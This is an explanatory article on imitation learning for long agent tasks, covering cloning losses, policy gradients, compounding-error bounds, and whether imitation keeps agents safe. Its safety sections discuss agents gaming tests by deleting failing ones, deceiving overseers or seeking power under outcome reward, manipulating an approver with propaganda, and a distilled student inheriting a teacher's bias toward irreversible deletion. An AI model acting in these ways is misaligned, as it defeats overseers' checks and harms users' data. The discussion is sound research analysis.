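# Step-by-step imitation of experts as a route to long tasks

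## Learning a long task by copying an expert one step at a time

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns a skill from records of a person or system that already has it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, call the source of those records the expert, though the term "demonstrator" is also common. The simplest method is behavior cloning. The learner sees a situation from the records and predicts what the expert did next, and a training algorithm adjusts the learner to make the expert's choice more likely. Training scores each prediction separately and doesn't measure whether the learner could finish the task by itself.

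Engineers have applied step-by-step imitation to vehicles and flight simulators since around 1990. It is now also a standard way to turn a language model into an agent, a program that works through a task by issuing commands and reading the results.

### A bug fix in thirty steps

Suppose a user reports that a calendar library turns 29 February into 1 March, and an agent receives the report and a copy of the code. The agent searches for the function that handles dates, opens some files, writes a short script that reproduces the error, edits the code, runs the tests, reads a failure message and edits again. After 30 steps it submits a fix. That length is realistic. *SWE-Next* (2026), a collection of training tasks from real software projects, allowed its expert models up to 40 steps per task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns.

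Each command is an *action*, and the text that comes back is an *observation*. The *state* is the situation in which the agent chooses its next action. For a language-model agent, it consists of the bug report plus every action and observation so far, so the state at step 12 contains all of the first eleven steps. It does not include files the agent has not opened. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(action | state); here it is the language model. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, from report to submission, and the *horizon*, T, is the number of steps, here 30. An *outcome reward* is a score for the whole trajectory: 1 if the project's tests pass on the final code and 0 if they fail. A *verifier* is the program that runs the tests and returns the score.

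The expert is also a policy, and it need not be perfect. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) allow it to be any policy. Their learner trains on the expert's trajectories without seeing any rewards, but they measure its quality by how far its expected reward falls short of the expert's.

### The loss, worked out

Behavior cloning minimizes this sum over the steps of a recorded trajectory:

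$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t^{*} \mid s_t^{*})$$

Here $s_t^{*}$ is the recorded state at step t, $a_t^{*}$ is the action the expert took there, and θ denotes the network's adjustable weights. A step adds nothing to the loss if the policy gives the expert's action probability 1, and the amount it adds grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a paper on bug-fixing agents, uses the same loss, averaged over steps instead of summed. When the policy is a pretrained language model, the procedure is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

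Shrink the bug to one that an expert fixes in three steps, and suppose the half-trained policy gives the expert's actions the probabilities below.

| Step | Expert's action | Policy's probability for it | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the date function | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| 2 | Edit the leap-year check | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 3 | Run the tests | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| | **Total loss** | | **1.022** |

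Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total loss equals −ln(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9) = −ln 0.36, or about 1.022. In the states the expert met, the policy would make all three of the expert's choices 36% of the time. Most of the loss comes from the edit, which has a probability of 0.5. If training raises that probability to 0.8, the total loss falls to 0.552.

No term in the loss measures whether the bug is gone. If all tests pass after step 3 in one version of the record and two fail in another, a verifier would return 1 for the first and 0 for the second. But both versions have the same three states, actions and probabilities, so the loss is 1.022 for both and the weights change identically. In a longer record, the output of a test run at step 14 does become part of the state at step 15, but only as input text for the policy.

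The loss also gives good and bad steps the same weight. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reports that trajectories ending in a working fix often contain failed attempts and malformed commands. Unless someone removes these steps, they count as much as the edit that solved the problem.

A language model writes each action as a sequence of tokens, which are word fragments. The log-probability of an action is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the total is the same whether a "step" means a token or a whole command.

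### Scoring the attempt as a whole

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from a different quantity, the expected outcome reward over the agent's own attempts:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(\tau) \right]$$

The symbol τ is a trajectory that the current policy produced, and R(τ) is its score. No expert appears in the formula.

The difficulty is that the score arrives once, at the end, while the network has to change its behavior at each of 30 steps. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, derive the classic solution, the policy gradient. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's part drops out of the gradient because it does not depend on θ. What remains is

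$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

The agent tries the task, and training then makes every action in the attempt more likely in proportion to the attempt's score. Practitioners often subtract a baseline from the score first, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does in its version for language models. If the agent tries the calendar bug eight times and succeeds twice, the average score is 0.25. With that average as the baseline, every action in the two successful attempts gets a weight of +0.75, and every action in the six failures gets −0.25.

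When a whole attempt receives one score, every action in it gets the same credit or blame. A pointless file search at step 6 of a successful attempt gets as much credit as the decisive edit at step 19. The difference emerges only over many attempts, because the edit appears more often in successes than in failures, while the search appears in both. Credit assignment is the task of working out which actions earned the score. Zhang argues that it gets harder as agents take more turns, since one wrong command at turn 3 can make an attempt fail, and dozens of correct commands after it then receive the same penalty.

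Cloning and the policy gradient have similar training rules. Both add up gradients of log π, but cloning uses the expert's actions and gives each a weight of 1, while the policy gradient uses the agent's own actions and weights them by the result.

In an invented example, experts who see a certain error message patch the calling code in 70% of the records and rewrite the faulty function in 30%. Patching leads to a working fix 40% of the time, and rewriting does so 80% of the time. The cloning loss is lowest when the policy reproduces the 70/30 split. If the rest of the task goes as it did for the experts, that policy succeeds 52% of the time. The RL objective is highest when the policy always rewrites, which succeeds 80% of the time. If the records include test results, they contain enough information to prefer rewriting, but the cloning loss doesn't use those results.

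### Three methods that resemble behavior cloning

Inverse reinforcement learning also begins with demonstrations, but it uses them to infer a reward function, a formula for what the expert was trying to achieve. A second stage then trains a policy to maximize that reward. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A clone learns to turn right at a particular intersection and may fail at one the expert never visited. The inverse method might instead infer that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and the robot can then plan its own route. However, the demonstrations don't determine a unique reward function. Many fit the same data, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior. Because the second stage optimizes total reward over a whole trajectory, inverse reinforcement learning is not a per-step method,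 even though its data came from an expert.

Approval-based training also works one step at a time. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) let the agent propose an action and have an overseer score how useful it looks for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what happens. Training then maximizes the reward for that step alone. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one such scheme as replacing an imitation signal with an approval signal. In the bug example, an overseer might give a high score to an unusual debugging trick that no expert ever used. Behavior cloning would penalize the trick, because any probability the policy assigns to it is taken from the recorded action. Unlike cloning, approval-based training doesn't need someone who can perform a good step, only an overseer who can recognize one.

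Ordinary pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, is the method most similar to step-by-step imitation. It uses the same logarithmic loss, and Foster and colleagues include text generation among the applications of imitation learning. The two methods differ in which tokens count toward the loss. If a log of the calendar repair appeared in pretraining data, the model would learn to predict all of it, including the error messages that the test program printed. In agent fine-tuning, those messages stay in the state but are left out of the loss. The training recipe in *SWE-Master* (2026) masks them so that the model learns to reason and act rather than to predict program output. Pretraining text also comes from many writers with different aims, while agent trajectories come from demonstrators working on tasks of the kind the agent will face.

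### What is short-sighted and what is not

A *myopic objective* scores each step without credit for its effects on later steps. Behavior cloning strictly fits this definition because the policy's actions have no effects during training. Suppose the policy puts 99% of its probability on a wrong edit at step 3. The loss for that step is large, but the wrong edit never runs, so step 4 still starts from the state that followed the expert's edit. Once the policy works alone, its mistakes take effect and can lead it into states that no expert recorded, where further mistakes become more likely.

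Training on one step at a time can still produce far-sighted behavior. An expert may write a reproduction script at step 9 because it will confirm the fix at step 27. A policy that copies the expert also writes the script at step 9, and the script is just as useful at step 27, even though no part of the training signal connected the two steps. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about myopic training in general, noting that models trained to predict one token at a time still produce coherent paragraphs.

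There is some direct evidence that language models look ahead internally. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as one about a person who handles financial records, where the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it names the profession. In the 14-billion-parameter model, they found internal features for "accountant" that were already active before the article. Switching such features off made the correct "an" less likely. On rhyming couplets, however, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead. The models had also been instruction-tuned, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of next-token prediction. It still weakens the inference that a policy trained on a one-step loss will look only one step ahead. This matters for safety as well as capability, since part of the appeal of imitation is that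 it gives an agent no reward for schemes whose benefits come many steps later.

### From a driving network to language-model agents

Histories of this approach usually start with Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988), which described a neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network had 29 hidden units, took in a coarse camera image and range-finder readings, and output a steering direction. It drove the van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through the trees on campus. It learned from 1,200 simulated road pictures, each paired with a computed steering direction that would bring the van back to the center of the road, so it did not yet copy a driver.

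Soon afterwards, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau trained the network on about five minutes of a person's driving, with the current camera image as input and the person's steering as the target. The network could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road that were not in its training data. But a competent driver stays in the middle of the road and so never demonstrates how to get back there, a problem the method still has. To address this, Pomerleau used software to make 14 extra versions of each camera image, shifted sideways, and corrected the steering direction to match.

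In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) took a similar approach with a decision tree instead of a neural network. They logged people's actions in a flight simulator, induced the tree from the logs, and used it as an autopilot to fly the simulated plane along a prescribed flight plan.

When the policy is a language model, pretraining has already given it knowledge of code and of how people describe their work. The demonstrator is now often a stronger model, which papers call the teacher, and the learner is called the student. For *SWE-Next*, the teachers were Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, which supplied about 3,700 trajectories. *From Patches to Trajectories* describes fine-tuning on long teacher trajectories as the dominant way to build open software agents. Some agents trained this way perform respectably. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, *From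 SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) lists a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter agent that resolves 31.7% and a 32-billion-parameter one that resolves 62.4%.

These figures do not come from the per-step signal alone. Pretraining contributed to them, and the usual pipeline discards teacher trajectories whose final code fails the tests, so the outcome can affect the training set even though it is not part of the loss. The share of resolved issues also does not show whether the same recipe would work on tasks ten times as long. This leaves open how much multi-step competence an agent can get from the per-step signal by itself.

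## Does copying a far-sighted expert keep an agent short-sighted?

An agent that fixes bugs for a test-based reward might try deleting the test that fails. If the verifier accepts the result, training makes the deletion more likely next time. A clone of careful engineers gets no such lesson, since nobody in its records deleted a test. The safety argument for imitation generalizes from cases like this:

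1. Outcome reward reinforces any behavior that leads to a high score. That includes deceiving whoever gives the score and gaining power that makes later scores easier to get.
2. Imitation reinforces only what the expert did.
3. The expert did not deceive anyone or seek power.
4. Therefore, of two equally capable agents, the imitator is safer.

The argument holds only if the expert is trustworthy, because an agent that faithfully copies a fraudster will commit fraud. It also assumes that imitation can produce an agent as capable as its rival.

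### What outcome reward reinforces

The policy gradient reinforces behavior that scores well, regardless of how the agent earned the score. If engineers reward a simulated robot for the distance it covers, it may learn to exploit a flaw in the physics simulation and fling itself across the map. A robot that copies recorded human walking stays closer to a human gait. So the premise is right about the direction in which outcome reward pushes an agent.

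RL can reinforce a deception only if it occurs in training, and an agent is unlikely to find one that needs forty correct moves by chance. The risk is larger when pretraining has already taught the model enough about people and computers to attempt the deception on purpose.

RL also includes methods that don't reward outcomes. In approval-based training, for example, a trick isn't rewarded just because it works. The premise is a reason against rewarding results, but by itself it gives no reason to prefer imitation to step-by-step approval.

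### Three meanings of "short-sighted"

It is tempting to expect more from imitation than an absence of bad incentives, namely that a per-step loss will produce a short-sighted agent. But "short-sighted" can mean three things. A *myopic objective*, such as the cloning loss, belongs to the training process. *Myopic cognition* belongs to the trained policy: the computation behind each action takes no account of anything beyond the next step. An agent with *near-term ends* may plan as far ahead as it likes, but everything it is after comes soon, such as approval of its next message. These three agents combine the properties differently:

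| Agent | What training scored | How far ahead it plans | When its ends come due |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clone of a strategist with a five-year plan | Each step separately | Five years | In five years |
| A game player that has memorized a good reply to every position | The result of the game | Not at all | At the end of the game |
| An adviser that wants only approval of its next suggestion | Each suggestion separately | As far as its client can judge | At once |

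The adviser is based on an example from *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training to get power. A client wants to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year and has no idea how. The AI's only goal is the reward for the next step it suggests, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of the reward. If the client can recognize good steps but can't invent them, the AI's best strategy is to suggest steps that really lead to the money.

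Carlsmith considers this arrangement a good deal safer than an AI that wants the billion dollars itself. If the client misjudges the plans, the result is plans that look good but fail, rather than plans designed for a takeover. But he cautions that some long-term plans may be too hard for people to check, that developers may lack the control over an AI's goals that the arrangement requires, and that someone could fairly easily convert the adviser into a dangerous long-term planner.

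The strategist's clone is the hard case for imitation. A policy π produces a trajectory τ with probability

$$P(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where p describes the environment. If the clone gives every action the same probability as the strategist does, in every state either of them can reach, the whole product is the same for both. Suppose the strategist spends three years befriending board members in order to oust the chairman. The clone does so equally often, although its training never gave a step credit for what came later. A myopic objective therefore puts no limit on how far ahead the resulting behavior reaches.

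Imitation training never rewarded the clone for departing from the strategist to gain something later, so a perfect clone is exactly as dangerous as the strategist. But a real clone is trained on records of only some states, and more than one policy can fit those records. One policy might predict what the strategist would do, while another might pursue the strategist's aim. The loss can't distinguish them where they choose the same actions, but they may behave differently in a situation the strategist never faced.

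### The dispute over myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has argued that myopic objectives have major drawbacks and no clear safety benefit. He counts imitation as myopic because each step can be rewarded for how closely it matches the expert.

The drawback is easiest to see when an agent is trained on approval. An overseer who scores an email as soon as the agent sends it must predict how the recipient will react. With ordinary RL, she can wait for the reply and base the reward on that. Similarly, a program can tell who won a game of Go, but scoring each move on its merits takes someone who already understands the game very well.

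Ngo's case against the benefit rests on an equivalence. Let M(s, a) be the approval an overseer gives to action a in state s. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 by which an agent shrinks rewards that come one step later. Then define a reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where s′ is the next state. Suppose an action gets an approval of 10, the best action in the next state would get 8, and γ is 0.9. The reward is 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. An agent that takes this 2.8 and acts as well as possible afterwards collects 2.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 10 in total, which is the approval we started with. So maximizing total reward over the task and maximizing approval one step at a time favor the same actions. If looking ahead helps an agent do the one, it helps with the other, and a myopic objective is no evidence of myopic cognition.

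The equivalence assumes that the agent can't interfere with the scoring. Ngo acknowledged that if it could, ordinary RL would give it a reason to seek out chances to raise its own reward, while myopic training would not. He thought an agent was unlikely to discover such tampering by accident if its developers took basic precautions.

Rohin Shah agreed that myopic training probably doesn't produce myopic cognition but defended the training on other grounds. He thought a small mistake in a reward function can make a catastrophe worth pursuing, while a small mistake in approval is unlikely to. His example was an agent in a boat-racing game that drove in circles because its reward function rewarded this. A person scoring its moves would not have approved. Ngo answered that an overseer who wants berries, and approves of whatever she expects to yield more of them, will also approve of gaining power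 that helps with berries. Shah thought she would object once she saw the agent trying to take over the world. They agreed that they mainly differed on whether people can judge an action other than by estimating its consequences.

Ngo also worried about manipulation. Suppose an AI writes a novel and gets a score for each paragraph. To judge the opening, the overseer predicts how the book will continue, and the predicted book contains pro-AI propaganda. If reading it sways her, she scores the opening higher, and training reinforces the plan to manipulate her.

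Evan Hubinger replied that this can't happen when the score is only a distance from what the overseer would have written. She never judges the AI's paragraph, so propaganda doesn't improve the score unless she would have written it too. Ngo called this reasonable but doubted that imitation could compete with other methods. Abram Demski objected that a system shouldn't be called myopic just because it copies a far-sighted one step by step, since the result hardly differs from the original. He wanted a definition under which small errors in the training signal lead only to small errors in outcomes. Independent slips in a copied expert's answers would meet that standard, but a mistake about human values that spreads into every later conclusion would not.

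For behavior cloning, both Hubinger and Demski seem to be right. A clone has no judge to fool during training, which is an advantage over training on either approval or outcome reward. But that does not make it short-sighted, and its safety depends on whom it copies. Hubinger accepted that copying a deceiver yields deception, and proposed copying a safe target instead. His target was an idealized person who can consult copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies. He thought even this would probably not be capable enough. Critics objected that the copy would either lack the long-range reasoning that made the target useful or have that reasoning along with its dangers.

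### How later words shape earlier computation

Next-token training is not even strictly myopic inside the network. Current language models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers and store intermediate results called hidden states. When the network predicts a later token, it reads the stored states of earlier ones. An error at token 200 can therefore change how the network processes token 50. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) write the gradient of the total loss as

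$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss at position j and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position i. The terms with j greater than i reward computation that pays off later.

None of this rewards an agent for steering its situation. The tokens come from the record, so the loss at token 200 can change what the network computes while it reads token 50, but not which token is there. Cloning is therefore myopic about actions, but it can still train the network to compute things early that help with later predictions. In agent fine-tuning, the network learns to extract useful information even from error messages that developers leave out of the loss, because that information helps it predict later commands.

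Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why hidden states might contain information about later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something at one position that is useless there but helps at later positions. In *breadcrumbs*, whatever helps predict the next token also happens to help predict later ones. To find out which matters more, they trained transformers with the later-to-earlier gradient terms removed. These models could still use earlier hidden states, but errors at later positions could not train the network to compute those states differently.

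The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. The network read 64 random numbers, and at randomly chosen positions the correct answer was a sum of sines computed from the previous ten. Computing one sine per position and adding them up later is much easier than computing ten at once. When 30% of positions required the sum, models with ordinary training reached a normalized loss of 0.003. Models trained without the later-to-earlier terms reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. Ordinary training kept a large advantage even when only 1% of positions required the sum.

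On ordinary text, removing the extra gradient terms made little difference. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 without those terms. A version that could not read earlier positions reached only 5.33, so the model trained without the terms kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Among Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in the larger ones.

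Later work looked for planning inside larger models. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to produce that word and also to choose earlier words that fit it. This standard helps avoid mistaking stored information for a plan. A model that can only count 0, 2, 4, 6, for example, has a very predictable future but plans nothing. By this standard, planning improved with size. Qwen-3 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a", even when the coming noun required "an", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right. When the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models failed, amplifying their features for the coming noun made the correct article much more likely.

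Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested rhyming couplets in three model families. They trained simple classifiers called probes to predict the second line's rhyme word from hidden states at the line break. The word was on average eight tokens away, and the probes predicted it better in larger models. In general text, probes looking that far ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the swap redirected up to 63% of completions to the other rhyme, though this estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it did almost nothing. Those models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, even though rhyme information was detectable at the break.

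The amount of preparation also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information the computation before an answer shares with the states that produce each later token. On text generated from a formal grammar, the overlap was mainly with the next few tokens. On path-finding problems it extended much further, even in models trained only to predict the next token.

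These experiments add to the evidence that a model trained with a one-step loss doesn't necessarily think only one step ahead. But they involve sentences, couplets and small puzzles, while an agent's plan may span dozens of commands. They don't settle how far ahead a cloned agent plans, or what goals it plans for.

### Traits that the records don't show

Imitation can reinforce more than what the expert did, because training changes weights that the policy uses in every state, including states missing from the records. When the expert is another language model, the student can pick up some of its habits even though they never appear in the training data.

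In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks that called for destroying something, which gave it a bias toward deletion. This model, the teacher, then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks such as reading files. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "wipe", and trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. They tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either destroy something or take a milder action.

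The student chose destruction first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Results from the three training runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. Some of the effect came from the style of the plans, which taught students to commit to an action immediately. A control student, whose teacher had practiced the same tasks with reversible actions, chose destruction 6.9% of the time. In another test, the agents could investigate before acting, and their commands took effect. The biased student destroyed something irreversibly in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 11.2% for the control and 6.4% for the original model.

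Dang and colleagues could not determine how the bias passed from teacher to student. The visible actions in the biased teacher's plans were milder than those in the control's, so a student that copied only those actions would have become more cautious. The filter may have leaked information through which tasks it kept, but with larger models it kept most of the data and the bias still transferred. Another possibility is that training on a teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that students picked up a teacher's preferences from sequences of numbers, mainly when both had started from the same base model. If a shared base model matters this much, records of human work should be less likely to transfer bias in this way.

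The experiment tested a crude habit, not a hidden long-term aim. Students almost always obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything. The researchers also trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, and its students did not pick up that rule, though the teacher had learned it less strongly. Even so, the results weaken a part of the safety argument that had looked secure, because a developer can read every recorded action, find nothing wrong and still train an agent with the teacher's bad habit.

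### Whether the imitator can be equally capable

The case for imitation can also weaken when agents are compared at equal capability, because a developer who uses less RL most likely needs a stronger pretrained model to make up the difference. If the danger comes mostly from how smart the underlying model is, a weaker model with more RL could be safer at the same level of usefulness. Any useful agent also has to learn some of what RL teaches, such as a fair idea of its own abilities.

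Safety researchers disagree about whether a smaller model trained with RL is safer than a larger imitator. Some think the kind of RL matters more than the amount, and would avoid rewards from human judges whom an agent can fool with an outcome that only looks right. They prefer a smaller model trained with step-by-step approval to a larger imitator. Others think changing the objective away from imitation is more likely to cause trouble than scaling up the imitator. No experiment described here compares the two approaches at matched capability.

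For long projects, an imitator may be unable to match its rival. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, considers a transformer trained to imitate a game-playing program as it improves over a million rounds of RL. The program improves because an algorithm keeps changing its weights. The transformer's weights are frozen after training, so it would have to reproduce the effect of those changes in its temporary activations. Byrnes thinks this is possible in principle with unlimited computing power but hopeless in practice. By the same reasoning, a model could imitate a person as she is today, or as she would be after a month of studying introductory category theory, but not the years-long process of building a new field.

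Critics replied that a language model can write notes and read them later, and that the stored hidden states of those notes could do the job of updated weights. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which developers train a model on text containing no linear algebra and then give it a textbook on the subject. Every time the model produces a token, it has to make sense of the book again with the same weights and a fixed number of layers, and he predicts that it would never get far. His critics countered that each written explanation lets the next pass start from a conclusion that took the previous one all its layers to reach. Nobody had run the experiment at the time. Critics also objected that the limit, if it exists, comes from freezing a transformer's weights and would apply equally after RL.

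The disagreement matters less for tasks that take hours. Byrnes himself argues that a model that has read billions of lines of code can do eight hours of programming without learning anything new. For projects that last months, his view implies that developers will have to add a component that keeps updating the weights from experience, and the safety argument for imitation doesn't cover what the agent learns from those updates. An agent cloned from engineers who never delete a failing test would start out with the same habit, but further training on whether the tests pass could remove it.

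## How copying errors grow with the length of a task

Even a good clone makes occasional mistakes, and a long task gives it many chances to make them. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns to brake by copying people. Drivers who are braking usually keep braking for a while, so "brake if you just braked" predicts the recorded actions very well. On the road, the clone brakes once by mistake, the mistake becomes part of its next input, and it keeps braking, a failure that its accuracy on the recordings doesn't reveal.

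### From one mistake to εT²

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the reward lost to copying errors can grow with the square of the number of steps in a task. Suppose the expert always chooses the same action in the same state, and the task has T steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. A developer can estimate ε by testing the clone on recordings of the expert held back from training.

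Now imagine the clone and the expert starting from the same point, with the same luck. Until the clone first departs from the expert, both see the same states. The chance that it departs at a given step is therefore no greater than its error rate on the expert's states at that step, and over the whole task these chances add up to at most Tε. After a departure, the clone loses at most the whole reward, which is T. So

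$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; T\varepsilon \times T = \varepsilon T^2$$

where J is expected total reward, π* is the expert and π̂ is the clone. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to go wrong, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil. On a task with a single pass/fail score, the clone can lose at most 1, and the limit is εT.

Suppose ε is 0.001 at every step, T is 100 and each bad step costs 1. If the clone never repairs its first error, an error at step t spoils the remaining T − t + 1 steps, and the expected cost is

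$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \approx 4.9$$

If it repairs every error at once, each step is bad with probability 0.001 and the expected cost is 0.1. The gap widens quickly as tasks get longer:

| Steps | Cost if the first error is never repaired | Cost if every error is repaired at once | Chance of no error at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 97.0% |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 90.5% |
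| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 81.9% |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 36.8% |

If the clone doesn't recover from its mistakes, going from 100 steps to 200 multiplies its total loss by almost four. At 1,000 steps the growth has slowed, because the loss can't exceed the number of steps, T.

For T = 100, the formula εT² gives 10, about twice the true 4.9, because errors late in the task leave few steps to spoil. But a clone that errs only at step 1, with probability 0.1, has the same average error rate and loses 10. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an imitation problem in which the loss reaches the εT² limit in this way. It also cites a sequence-prediction task in which a second error can cancel the first. This cancellation hardly helps, since the formula for that task gives 4.7 mistakes with the numbers above, compared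 with 4.9.

### What an expert could repair and what the clone repairs

The *recoverability parameter*, μ, measures how much damage one wrong action can do. Let Q*ₜ(s, a) be the expected reward from step t onward if the agent takes action a in state s and the expert takes over at the next step. Then

$$\mu = \max_{s,a,t}\,\big[\,Q^{*}_t(s,\pi^{*}(s)) - Q^{*}_t(s,a)\,\big]_+$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. If a coding agent makes a bad edit under version control, an expert can undo it with one command, and μ is about 1. If the agent deletes the only copy of a database, μ may be close to T.

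Ross and colleagues proved that the clone loses at most μTε, where ε is now its error rate in the states the clone itself reaches. To see why, suppose the clone performs the first k steps and the expert performs the rest. Moving the handover one step later replaces one of the expert's actions with the clone's. The two actions differ with probability ε, and a difference adds at most μ to the loss. After T such moves, the clone is doing the whole task and has lost at most μTε. In the worked case, this limit is 0.1 when μ = 1. If an error ruins every later step, μ is 100 and the limit is 10, the same as εT².

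However, μ is calculated as if an expert repairs the mistake. Suppose one command always undoes a bad edit, but no recording contains a bad edit. The clone may then choose wrongly at every step after its first mistake and lose 4.9, even though μ is only 1.

Spencer and colleagues derive a limit on the loss using C, the largest ratio of how often the clone visits a state to how often the expert does. The loss is at most CμTε or εT², whichever is smaller. If μ = 1 and the clone visits no state more than five times as often as the expert, the loss in the worked case is at most 0.5. But if the clone reaches states that the expert never visits, C is infinite and only the quadratic limit remains.

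A language-model agent's state includes everything it has done so far, so after a mistake that no expert made, every later state is one that no expert visited. Taken literally, this means C is always infinite. That overstates the problem, because a network generalizes between similar histories, but the formula can't be used to work out by how much. Developers can also narrow the gap between the states the clone reaches and those in the demonstrations, either by asking the expert what to do in states that the clone reached or by including mistakes and repairs in the demonstrations.

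### Tasks in which no method escapes the quadratic

Asking the expert doesn't help much in tasks where the learner can't recover from mistakes. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) shows that in these tasks, an error rate of κ in a single state can lead to a total loss on the order of κT² over T steps, even if the learner may query the expert.

The 2010 result takes ε as given and doesn't establish how large it has to be, so it left open whether a better method could get more out of the same demonstrations. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) points out that behavior cloning needs only one demonstration to match the expert exactly on Ross and Bagnell's own example. The paper also shows that for every algorithm given n demonstrations, there is some task with |S| possible states on which it loses at least on the order of |S|T²/n.

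The constructed task has one common state, many rare ones and a dead end. The expert's action leads to a fresh random state, while any other action leads to the dead end, where there is no reward for the rest of the attempt. Each rare state comes up with probability 1/(n + 1) per step, where n is the number of demonstrations, so the demonstrations miss many of them. With 999 demonstrations and ten rare states, the clone has about a 0.4% chance at each step of meeting a state that no demonstration covered at that step, where it can only guess. Querying the expert does not help either, because a learner that strays is stuck in the dead end and learns nothing more. When the expert is deterministic, behavior cloning's loss is never of a higher order than this, so in the worst case it is as good as any other method.

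A learner can do better if it is given a model of how the environment responds to each action. Rajaraman and colleagues designed a method that splits the demonstrations in half and copies the expert in every state the first half covers. It uses the second half to estimate what expert attempts look like after they reach a state outside that coverage, then chooses the remaining actions so that its own attempts would look similar. For a deterministic expert, this lowers the loss to at most the order of |S|T^1.5/n. With 1,000 states, a million demonstrations and 100 steps, the loss is about 1 instead of 10, ignoring constants.

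The pessimistic result depends heavily on the assumption that the learner has a separate rule for every state at every step, so seeing what the expert does at step 5 teaches it nothing about step 6. Neural networks don't learn a separate rule for each step, so what they learn from one step can carry over to others.

### Counting demonstrations instead of errors

A network uses the same weights at every step. Foster and colleagues showed that this can remove the horizon from the loss altogether. They assume that the expert is deterministic, that the total reward lies between 0 and R, and that the learner's policy class Π, the set of policies it can express, contains the expert. A clone trained on n trajectories with the logarithmic loss then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

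$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. There is no T. On a pass/fail task R is 1, and the limit is the same for 30 steps as for 3,000. If every step carries a reward of up to 1, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square.

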